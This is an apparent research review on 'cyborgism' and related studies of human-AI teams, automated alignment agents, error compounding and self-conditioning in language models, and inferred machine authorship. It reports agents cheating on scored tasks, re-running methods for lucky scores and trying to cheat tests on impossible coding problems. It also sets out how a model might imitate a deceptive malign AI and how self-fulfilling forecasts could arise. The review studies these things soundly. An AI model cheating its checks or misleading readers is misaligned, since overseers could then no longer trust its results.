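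Janus argues that the sampling loop, which feeds a model's output back to it, gives the model a way it could examine itself. This answers a common objection that the network has no such loop because it computes each token in a single forward pass. The sampling loop makes some kind of self-examination possible, but the model's reports about itself may still be inaccurate. For firmer evidence, the group cites two 2025 Anthropic papers that studied models' internals. Its members also think the effect appears mainly in very large models, which independent researchers can seldom afford to study this way.

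Critics call these researchers "LLM whisperers" and accuse them of confirmation bias. The charge is hard to dismiss, as the last section's arithmetic shows. If 2% of a model's replies contain a striking remark about its inner life, a researcher who reads 100 replies has an 87% chance of seeing at least one such remark, and she will remember it. Antra suggests that a researcher can bring out a model's self-awareness by responding to signs of it and mirroring them back. But doing so puts her hypothesis into the context, where the model is likely to continue it. She could better separate a trait of the model from her own influence by counting every reply and comparing them with replies from conversations in which nobody raised the subject.

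Informal observation is still useful. The borgs campaigned to keep Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus available because they found its personality exceptional, a quality that a standard test might never have detected. They can be good at noticing odd behaviour even if they are wrong about its cause.

### Experiments on human-AI teams

Researchers have tested human-AI teams mostly on tasks much simpler than alignment research. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. The average team did worse than the person or the AI working alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). But teams did better than people without AI. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls this augmentation and reserves "synergy" for teams that beat both the person and the AI.

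Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams gained when people were better than the AI and lost when the AI was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the team 69%. A person who accepted every answer from the AI would have scored 73%, so on balance the overrides lowered the team's score by four points.

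In October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents keep up to date, estimated the average loss at 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). Stronger AI could explain the larger loss, but the two intervals overlap and the set of experiments has changed.

A cyborgist could reply that these experiments don't test people with long training, and some evidence supports this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies in the original meta-analysis and found that most of them gave participants little chance to learn when to trust the AI. It found tentative evidence that synergy was higher in studies that told people how their decisions had turned out. AI explanations were associated with positive synergy when people also got this feedback, and with negative synergy when they didn't.

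Alignment researchers rarely get such feedback. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that the field can't safely learn by trial and error, because researchers may discover that a safety assessment was wrong by releasing a dangerous system. A Loom user can therefore spend a thousand hours steering text and get very little practice at telling correct alignment ideas from merely plausible ones.

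### Agents that do the research themselves

In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators compared AI agents with experienced people on alignment problems that can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), in small open models. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could read one another's results but could not copy answers from a stronger model.

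For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the ten behaviours, with up to eight hours for each proposal. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods after every result, whereas the people got one attempt and never saw a score. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy measurements. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

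Another comparison in the study is more relevant to cyborgism. The researchers started 30 runs from a human proposal and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well. Human guidance at the start of a run had no measurable benefit, but nobody steered the agents during the run, which a cyborgist would do. The agents were also cheaper, using about $4 of model time per hour, while the human researchers earned $150. By the budget test, $1,000 buys 250 hours of an agent's work or less than seven hours of a person's. Searching for a method that raises a known score may therefore already be in its AI period.

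The results were worse for open questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model time and access to GPUs. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the original authors judged both of the agents' papers clear rejections, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

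The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the human authors started with, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned at least 36 hours of exploration and stopped after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and kept the same approach. Over 15 rounds of revision, their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, yet the agents finished with more than half of their budgets unspent.

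Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the work. The team plans to test newer models, which may do better.

Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta, argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that people and AI should do such research together. They want developers to build benchmarks and training data for this collaboration, from choosing problems to analysing results. They expect this to be faster than waiting for an AI that improves itself, and safer because people can guide each step.

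Weston and Foerster's paper contains no experiments to support either claim. They also want to accelerate AI research in general, including the work that leads to superintelligence, whereas Kees and Janus intended cyborgism to speed up alignment research without speeding up AI research as a whole, and treated general acceleration as a way to fail.

### Which premises agents have overtaken

The four weaknesses still describe base models, but they no longer describe the best systems a researcher can use. An agent that repairs crashed servers and finishes a six-day project is quite goal-directed and coherent, even if it forgets instructions and misjudges its deadline. Kees and Janus objected to giving models the abilities they lacked because this would bring dangerous agents closer. Developers have added many of those abilities anyway, so a cyborgist who declines to help now delays dangerous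 agents much less than in 2023.

They were also too pessimistic about how useful agents could be before they became an existential threat. The agents in the Anthropic study did valuable work on measurable problems while people still had time to check it. Nobody knows how long that will last, and the warning about agents still stands. Of the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues monitored, 2.4% involved cheating, mostly by re-running an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Bowkis and colleagues cite a higher rate for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time.

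Variance is still useful, but people are no longer the only ones who can exploit it, because a program can also select for novelty. On most of the problems in the Anthropic study, the agents converged on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same basic technique. When the researchers added a second model that rejected unoriginal proposals, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. The new method scored at least as well on the benchmarks but did worse in a broader test of behaviour. In a similar trial on power-seeking, the more novel method did much better in the broader test. Researchers therefore can't judge from novelty alone which idea to trust.

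Human judgement remains most valuable where no score exists. Bowkis and colleagues expect that in the early stages of automation, people will make most of the important judgements, such as whether a result will hold outside the experiment. They also warn that people are systematically wrong about some of these questions. If so, training an AI on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

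Selecting branches can do the same on a small scale. Suppose that one continuation in five contains an error that the writer can't see and that makes the argument look stronger. If she always keeps the most convincing of five continuations, about 67% of those she keeps will contain such an error. A person can therefore reliably supply the missing judgement only on questions where she can tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

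None of these studies tests a trained Loom user with a strong base model on an open alignment question. Kirgis and colleagues' design would suit such a test. A cyborgist, an agent and a researcher without AI could work on the same unpublished problem for the same length of time, and its original authors could grade all three papers without knowing who wrote which.

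## How a model's own text in the context changes what it writes next

A language model uses the text in its context as evidence about what kind of document it is continuing, even if it wrote that text itself. This is why one mistake makes more mistakes likely, and *Cyborgism* gives it as one reason base models get sidetracked or trapped in loops.

### Mistakes as evidence

Suppose that a model is continuing a list of factual statements. In its training data, careful writers produced 90% of such lists and careless writers 10%. A careful writer gets 5% of statements wrong and a careless one 50%. The chance that the first statement is wrong is

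0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095

If it is wrong, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the writer is careless:

(0.1 × 0.5) / 0.095 ≈ 0.53

The chance that the next statement is also wrong is then 0.47 × 0.05 + 0.53 × 0.5, or about 29%. One error has tripled it, and a second in a row would bring it to 46%. It can't rise above 50%, the careless writer's error rate. Correct statements lower it more slowly, because each error multiplies the odds that the writer is careless by ten, while each correct statement only about halves them. It therefore takes four correct statements to outweigh one error. Training pushes a real network's predictions towards the same result, though the network doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly.

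This mechanism alone widens the gap between good and bad runs, but it doesn't make the text worse on average. If the model samples every statement from these probabilities, the chance of an error in the hundredth statement, averaged over many lists, is still 9.5%. About nine lists in ten settle near an error rate of 5%, and the rest settle near 50%.

The average error rate rises from one statement to the next if the model also makes mistakes that neither kind of writer would have made. If it garbles 5% of the statements it would otherwise have got right, its error rate is 14.0% for the first statement and 14.9% for the second. The rate continues to rise because the model's mistakes look just like a careless writer's.

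### Compounding, self-conditioning and repetition

Three different effects can make generated text deteriorate, and writers on the subject often run them together.

*Error compounding* begins with a mismatch between training and use, which researchers call *exposure bias*. In pretraining the model always continues correct text, but in generation it continues its own output, which may drift away from anything in the training data, where its predictions are less reliable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) traces one remedy to a 2015 paper by Ranzato and colleagues, which proposed training language models by reinforcement learning so that they learn to recover from their own mistakes. Errors also compound in a more ordinary way, as when a wrong subtotal makes the final total wrong even if every later addition is correct.

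*Self-conditioning*, in the narrow sense, is a rise in a model's error rate caused by errors already in its context, as in the example of the two writers. It can happen even when the text isn't unusual, since lists with many mistakes are common in training data.

Repetition can reinforce itself even when the text contains no errors. Xu and colleagues reported in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) that the more often a sentence had already appeared, the more likely a model was to repeat it, so a loop gets harder to leave with each repetition.

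In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang and colleagues asked models questions that they tended to answer with an immediate yes or no. When the answer was wrong, the models went on to justify it with false claims, which they could often recognise as false when asked about them separately. The wrong yes or no had made a false explanation the likely continuation.

### Errors planted in a running total

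Sinha and colleagues tested self-conditioning on a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave a model a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the user names one word, and the model adds its number to a running total and replies with only the new total. The researchers scored a turn as correct if the model had updated its previous total correctly, so an old mistake did not count against later turns.

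Most of the models tested, which were open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, got the first turn right nearly every time. But even the best one, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. This could have been because longer contexts are harder to use, or because the contexts now contained mistakes.

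To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect in this condition. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted errors rose, even for the largest models. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at finding the most likely continuation of a context, and that a history of wrong answers is most likely to continue with another one.

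Because a running total is an artificial task, the team also looked for more realistic evidence. They read descriptions of failed runs by AI agents and counted those in which the agent kept repeating or building on its earlier mistakes. They put the share at roughly 20% for GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% for a shopping simulation and 48% for household tasks in a text world. The figures are imprecise because it is often a matter of judgement which step of a run was wrong.

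### Planted answers and repetition

In *Pigeonholing* (2026), Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues planted wrong answers in conversations with ten models. The simulated user asks a question, the transcript shows the assistant answering wrongly, and the user asks the same question again without objecting. On 43 problems about shapes, the planted answers lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 37%, compared with 39% when the user suggested a wrong answer. On controversial yes-or-no claims, the models abandoned their usual position 28% of the time when the transcript attributed the opposite view to them, compared with 18% when the user held that view.

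Nam and colleagues gave seven small open models multiple-choice science questions with four options, and planted earlier replies that gave one of the three wrong options, chosen at random. If the planted answer had only confused the models, about a third of their wrong answers would have matched it. Instead, between 45% and 87% matched after two planted replies, depending on the model, and between 75% and 99% matched after ten.

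This makes the experiment a better test of repetition than of self-conditioning. Few real users ask the same question ten times and accept the same answer each time, and the obvious way to continue such a transcript is to give that answer again. Planting correct answers also made the models' choices more uniform.

Repeating a reply in the context reduced variety on open-ended questions much more for some models than for others. Nam and colleagues took questions from real users and sampled 50 replies to each, then 50 more with one of the original replies appearing five times in the transcript. On one set of questions, the average number of different replies fell from 49 to 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 42 to 18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 48 to 46 for GPT-4.1. A cyborgist who wants variety therefore has a reason to keep near-copies of a passage out of the context, even when the passage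 is good.

### Conversations that go wrong early

In ordinary use, errors arise without anyone planting them. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied how this happens when a user explains a task bit by bit. They cut complete instructions into pieces. One instruction is a math problem about a boy called Jay, who wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour while two melt every 15 minutes. In the divided version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later messages.

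In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models were tested on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. On average, they scored 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages than when it arrived whole. Putting all the pieces into a single message brought the score back to 95% of the whole-instruction score, so splitting the instruction had lost little information.

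Most of the damage was to reliability. Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times and compared good runs (the 90th percentile) with bad ones (the 10th percentile). The score of a good run fell by only 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. We would expect a similar pattern from the two-writer example, in which runs that start well mostly stay good and runs that start badly don't recover. The more specific cause here was that the models tended to answer before they had all the information, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then keep relying on those early answers.

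Laban and colleagues also tried repeating the user's information. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks:

| How the user gives the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| In pieces, all in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| In pieces, one per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One per message, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
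| One per message, with a full recap at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The second and last rows are the most useful comparison because the final message in both contains every piece of the instruction. GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when an earlier conversation came before that message. The earlier conversation added the model's own replies, but no information about the task that the recap lacked.

Laban and colleagues did not edit those replies, so their study does not rule out other explanations. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a gap between what the user means and how the model interprets it. The two accounts are compatible, because a misreading in the first reply remains in the context as text.

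Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the effect of the replies on five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five still did worse when the instruction came in pieces, though Luna lost the least. The researchers then replayed finished conversations with the same user messages but replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged". The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller sample, they repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The gain was almost the same (0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short version), so a shorter context doesn't explain the improvement.

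Deleting the models' replies raised scores by 0.027 on average, only about a seventh of the average loss when the instruction came in pieces. That average combines large effects in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, deleting the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It helped a lot with writing commands for other software but hurt with writing code, where an earlier draft is often worth keeping. It also made one of the five models, DeepSeek V3.2, clearly worse.

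Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one edit improved the result, although most edits made no difference. Some of these improvements were probably luck, since the researchers had picked conversations with bad outcomes and a second attempt can succeed by chance. When they repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects, 43 had the same kind of effect every time.

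*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) attributes much more of the damage to earlier replies. It traces roughly 70% to 90% of errors in such conversations to wrong or misleading replies. It uses only conversations that the models handled well when given all the information at once. But tracing an error to an earlier reply doesn't show that the model would have succeeded without that reply. In the replays by Li and colleagues, about half of the failures turned into successes.

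### Whether errors must compound exponentially

A popular argument holds that long tasks are hopeless for systems that generate text one token at a time. If each step goes wrong with probability e, the chance of completing n steps without an error is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, this is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. Sinha and colleagues link the assumptions behind this formula to a 2023 talk by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

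Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. The number of steps a model can complete half of the time is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e), or about 0.69/e when e is small. An error rate of 1% gives 69 steps, and 0.1% gives 693. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can complete, so improvements that look tiny on single-step tests can have large effects on long tasks. In September 2025, they found that GPT-5 could add up 2,176 words in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every error made the final answer wrong, GPT-5's result would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 per word.

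The formula also assumes that e stays constant, and the experiment with planted errors shows that it can rise. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proposes a simple model of this, in which each past error adds a fixed amount to the chance of the next. The error rate at step t is then

e × (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

where c measures how strongly earlier errors affect later ones. If e is 1% and c is 0.05, the rate reaches 11% by step 50, and the expected number of errors up to that point is 2.1 instead of 0.5. The formula is only a qualitative approximation, with no values fitted to data, and it fails once the predicted rate approaches 100%. In the two-writer example, by contrast, the rate levels off at 50%. Which of these is closer to a real model probably depends on the task.

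The weakest assumption is that no error is ever repaired. Suppose that a correct piece of work goes wrong with probability e at each step, and that a flawed one gets repaired with probability r. In the long run, the share of time that the work spends in a flawed state is

e / (e + r)

With e at 1% and r at 20%, this is about 5%, and it doesn't grow with the length of the task. The exponential formula is the special case where r is zero.

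The agents in the last section show that r can't be zero in practice. They spent days on a project and ran hundreds of experiments, which takes far more than 100,000 tokens. If even one token in 10,000 were a fatal mistake, an agent would get through 100,000 tokens without one only about once in 22,000 attempts. Much of what an agent gets wrong is harmless or shows up quickly, for example when a program crashes with an error message.

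Models repair their mistakes less reliably when nothing outside the model points them out. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) cites earlier findings that models are poor at locating their own reasoning errors, though they can correct an error once someone tells them where it is. Errors are certain to compound exponentially only if nothing repairs them. Otherwise, how badly they compound depends on whether repairs keep up with new errors, and self-conditioning makes this harder by raising the rate of new ones.

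### Reasoning before answering

Sinha and colleagues repeated their test with Qwen3 models in thinking mode, in which reinforcement learning has trained the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier total was wrong. The reasoning traces didn't refer back to those totals, and the program deleted old traces after each turn, so little of the earlier text influenced the new answer. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step did not have this effect. Asking models to check their previous totals gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

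Thinking helps less in conversation than in the running total task. Laban and colleagues tested two models that reason before they answer, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and their performance dropped about as much as that of the other models. Their replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also in thinking mode when Nam and colleagues planted wrong answers. The tasks probably explain the difference. In the running total, the user's messages and the dictionary contain everything needed to calculate the answer again, and the rule is always clear. When the mistake is a misreading of what the user wants, a model can reason carefully and still start from the misreading.

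Nam and colleagues trained three small models on transcripts with planted mistakes. The models became much better at answering correctly despite such mistakes, but they did not reliably improve at correcting their own failed attempts. Lowering the temperature helped little in Laban and colleagues' conversations. Even at a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's good and bad runs were about 30 points apart, because a difference of one token in an early reply could change everything after it.

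### Clearing or summarising the context

A program can also remove the model's earlier text. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns of the running-total task in the context, the models stayed accurate for longer. This works because the latest total is all the next step needs from the earlier turns.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways of cutting text from the history of real conversations, using GPT-5.2 and three open models. In one example, a user asks for code that groups data with one method and later asks for a different method. The model carries over a setting that is wrong for the new method when the old code is in the context, but writes correct code when the old code is removed.

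Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often produced answers that a GPT-5 judge rated at least as good as those written with the full history, using about an eighth of the text. Deleting the whole conversation made the answers much worse. About 36% of the users' later messages made sense without any history, which helps explain why so much of the history could be removed. In the main experiment, the earlier replies came from the logs, not from the models under test. When Huang and colleagues used the models' own replies instead, the answers were still roughly as good without those replies as with them.

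*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* reports that deleting a model's earlier replies works very well if the user's messages contain the whole task. But in a test where models use software tools to handle telephone customers' problems, deletion reduced every model's success rate to zero, because the results of a model's actions appear only in its own turns.

The method proposed there is more selective. A second model reads only the user's messages, writes down what the user wants, and compares this with the earlier replies. The program then rebuilds the context from the result. The method raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 16% to 64% on difficult programming tasks delivered in pieces. On the telephone tasks, it avoided the collapse but did no better than keeping the full history.

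The second model was also vulnerable to the earlier replies. When its input included them as it inferred what the user wanted, the final answers were worse than with no intervention on two of three tasks. Telling it to ignore the replies did not solve this, so the designers had to remove them from its input.

### Starting again

Laban and colleagues advise users to open a new conversation when an old one goes wrong, and to put all their requirements into the first message. The table above supports this, because the models did nearly as well with all the pieces in one message as with the original instruction.

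They also suggest asking the model in the old conversation to summarize everything the user has said, then pasting the summary into the new one. This saves typing, but the model writes the summary with its own mistaken replies in its context, which is what misled the second model in the later study. It is safer for the user to copy their own messages. If some of the model's work is worth keeping, such as a draft or a function that passes its tests, the user can paste that in too.

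### A person who removes errors

In "Cyborgism", the person corrects the model's mistakes by pruning the branches where they occur. No study in this area has measured the effect of a person doing this. The closest evidence comes from the running-total experiment, where the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when given an error-free history. The single edits by Li and colleagues also suggest that removing the right passage can be enough, since one edit turned failure into success in 48% of the conversations where the answer was simply right or wrong.

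Pruning can also keep the error rate down, because a pruned branch is never fed back to the model. In the two-writer example, if a person prunes every error from the first four statements so that all four are correct, the chance of an error in the fifth falls from 9.5% to 5.4%. If she leaves one error among the four, the chance is about 11%.

She has to find the errors first, which Li and colleagues' results suggest is hard. Replies close to the end of a conversation were no more likely to matter than earlier ones, so she can't just check the latest paragraph. A false assumption may also look harmless until a later request depends on it. Once she finds it, Loom lets her return to the point where it entered and continue from there, but she loses everything the model wrote after that, including the correct parts.

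## When a model infers that a machine wrote the text

A model can treat a text as evidence about whether a person or a machine wrote it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) describes this as a safety problem. Suppose a researcher gives a base model the opening of a paper by a human expert on AI alignment. If the model infers that an AI probably wrote it, its best prediction is whatever that AI would write next. That AI could be misaligned, with aims that nobody intended, and could have written the paper to mislead people. The model could then produce misleading text without having such aims itself.

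### How the clues add up

Suppose machines wrote 10% of texts of this kind, and a machine is 20 times as likely as a person to produce the passage so far. The odds of machine authorship start at 1 to 9. Bayes' rule multiplies them by 20, giving 20 to 9, or a probability of 69%. If machines wrote half of such texts, the odds start even and rise to 20 to 1, or 95%. As machine-written text becomes more common, the same passage therefore supports a more confident guess that a machine wrote it.

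The evidence can also build up slowly. If a machine is only 1.5 times as likely as a person to write each paragraph, a model that starts with a 10% probability that the text is machine-written passes 50% at the sixth paragraph and 85% at the tenth. When the model continues its own text, each paragraph it writes adds to this evidence.

To infer that a machine wrote its own earlier output, a model must be better at detecting machine-written text than at avoiding writing it. If its output were indistinguishable from human writing, there would be no clues to detect. Hubinger and colleagues expect detection to be easier because some things are easier to check than to produce. For example, nobody has published the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, but anyone with a computer could check a proposed answer by multiplying.

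As with the two writers, sampling alone doesn't raise the model's estimate, on average, that a machine wrote the text. The estimate rises if the output has machine-like faults more often than the model's probabilities imply, or if a low temperature makes the text unnaturally regular.

Hubinger and colleagues give an example in which GPT-3.5, at a temperature of zero, wrote a bland essay about the future of AI. When they added "This article was written by" at the end, the model continued with "an AI writer". When the same words came directly after the title, it continued with "Sophia". The model may have inferred the author from the essay's style. But post-training may have taught this version of GPT-3.5 to call itself an AI, and a line about authorship at the end of an article may itself suggest a machine. Sophia is also the name of a well-known robot.

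### Requests that people could hardly fulfil

The quality of a text can also suggest that a machine wrote it. An exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, but from a program by 2022. Hubinger and colleagues worry about a model that has to continue a full solution to the alignment problem, dated a year from now. Human researchers are unlikely to produce one so soon, so the model may infer that a malign superintelligence wrote it to deceive its readers.

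Suppose the model gives a probability of one in 10,000 that such an AI exists and would publish the document. The malign explanation would then have a probability of about 9% if honest researchers had a one-in-1,000 chance of producing the document, and about 91% if they had a one-in-100,000 chance. *Conditioning Predictive Models* makes the general point that getting more out of a model means conditioning on something less likely, which adds risk.

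These numbers depend on how likely a malign AI would be to publish that document. If only one in a hundred malign AIs would publish it, the 91% falls back to 9%. There are also more ordinary explanations for an impressive title. When Hubinger and colleagues gave a post-trained GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. It had apparently inferred that a paper with this title would not contain a full solution.

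Feeding results back makes the text less plausible at each step. If a model simulates a year of research and a user pastes the results into a new prompt, that prompt describes a world where a year's work appeared overnight. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer many separate runs, each from a plausible starting point. A long path in Loom is closer to the repeated feedback they warn against, although the paragraphs of a story are far less suspicious than a sudden scientific breakthrough.

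### Predictions that make themselves true

A model may also conclude that it wrote the text itself. Almost any continuation is then correct. Suppose the text reads "The next colour this model names is". If the model gives "blue" a probability of 100%, it will write "blue" and be right, but "red" would have worked equally well. Unlike with ordinary text, nothing outside the model determines what comes next, so Hubinger and colleagues think it would be very hard to guarantee anything about the output.

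As a remedy, "Cyborgism" favours a model that treats any input as if it had appeared on the internet and predicts what would follow it there, no matter who wrote it. It leaves open how to ensure that training produces such a model. But it expects companies to work on the problem anyway, because a model that only predicts its own next words isn't much use.

They are more concerned about forecasts that people act on. Suppose investors act on a model's forecast of a stock market crash. If the model forecasts a 20% chance, they stay calm, and a crash happens 20% of the time. If it forecasts 99%, they sell, and a crash happens 99% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate, but the outcome is easier to predict when investors sell. The average surprise, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happens, is 0.72 bits for the first forecast and 0.08 for the second. A model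 that searched for the forecast with the lowest average surprise would choose 99%, which would make a crash almost certain.

Pretraining doesn't reward such a search, since the text already exists when the model predicts it. Hubinger and colleagues worry about how a more capable model would generalise to cases where its predictions do have an effect. They consider having people commit to ignoring a forecast whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, then asking the model to predict what happens in that case. The forecast then wouldn't influence the people it describes, but other AI systems could still anticipate it and act on it. The researchers would therefore rather ask about worlds without powerful AI.

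### Keeping the predicted author human

The same approach could make a human author more likely. A prompt might describe a disaster that destroyed the world's chip factories, or even a nuclear war that a group of alignment researchers survived. The model would then have less reason to attribute their later work to an AI. But each added event is unlikely, and no prompt can rule out a malign AI that already exists and can fake the evidence.

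Developers could also label training documents with their dates and web addresses, train only on text written before powerful AI existed, or remove machine-written text. Hubinger and colleagues see problems with all of these. Older text leaves out recent knowledge, filters miss some machine-written text, and a malign AI could persuade people to write text that serves its goals.

Their simplest advice is to ask for less. A user can make increasingly ambitious requests and stop when the answers no longer improve, because going further adds risk without benefit. They think careful prompting could safely produce answers as good as those of the best imaginable group of human experts, but no better. This suits a cyborgist, who usually wants a useful next paragraph and can set the larger goals herself.

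### Can models recognise their own text?

Experiments on authorship have mostly tested whether a model can recognise its own writing. But the worry is that a model might recognise text as machine-written, which it could do without knowing which machine wrote it.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked models which of two news summaries they had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse, and Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of the two GPT models. All three models found human summaries the easiest to tell from their own, and this is the comparison most relevant to Hubinger and colleagues' worry. However, the human summaries came from news sites and may have had a recognisable house style.

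The models also tended to prefer their own summaries. To test whether recognition causes this *self-preference*, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose with it. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or readability, followed the same trend, so the link wasn't limited to recognition training. These results still show only a correlation. In a more direct test, the researchers put false labels on the summaries. On one of two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name, so apparent authorship can change a model's judgement of a text.

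Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, found no consistent self-recognition in ten models. They had each model write questions that might help it identify its own answers, collected answers from all ten, and asked each model to find its own. The models may have picked the better answer instead, since Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time, well below chance. Position and length also affected the choices, and high scores on particular questions often came from distinctive formatting or refusals.

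Quality could also explain part of the earlier result, since GPT-4 was the strongest of the three models Panickssery and colleagues tested. But quality can't easily explain the effect of the false labels.

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. When asked which of the ten had written a text, the models were right about 10–11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, though these models had written only 40% of the texts. In a separate test, each model was asked whether it had written a text itself. Most scored below 90%, the accuracy a model would get by always answering no.

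A model can fail these tests even when it recognizes its own writing, because it doesn't know its own name or is reluctant to take credit. GPT-5 reasoned in one case that GPT-5 had not been released yet, and in another that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) still describes self-recognition as contested. It also cites evidence that separate classifiers can identify the source of generated text very accurately, so the text contains clues to its source even if the models don't use them.

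### Recognition without a verdict

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs in models' next-token probabilities that the models recognize their own text. They measured *entropy*, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few next tokens. Five post-trained models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model's predictions had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's answers. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

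Base models showed almost no such difference. Across successive versions of OLMo 3, an open model, the difference first appeared after instruction tuning. This fits earlier work by Ackerman and Panickssery, summarised in *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), in which a post-trained version of Llama 3 recognised its own text and the base version did poorly. The worry about inferred authorship was originally about pure predictors, but in these experiments recognition was clearest in assistants. The results don't rule out that a base model can tell machine-written text in general from human text.

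G. and Lindsey traced part of the drop in entropy to surprise. When recent tokens are close to what the model predicted, its next predictions become more confident, so lower entropy doesn't have to mean that the model represents the text as its own. The practical result for a cyborgist may be the same either way, since a post-trained model is likely to offer less variety when the context consists of its own unedited text.

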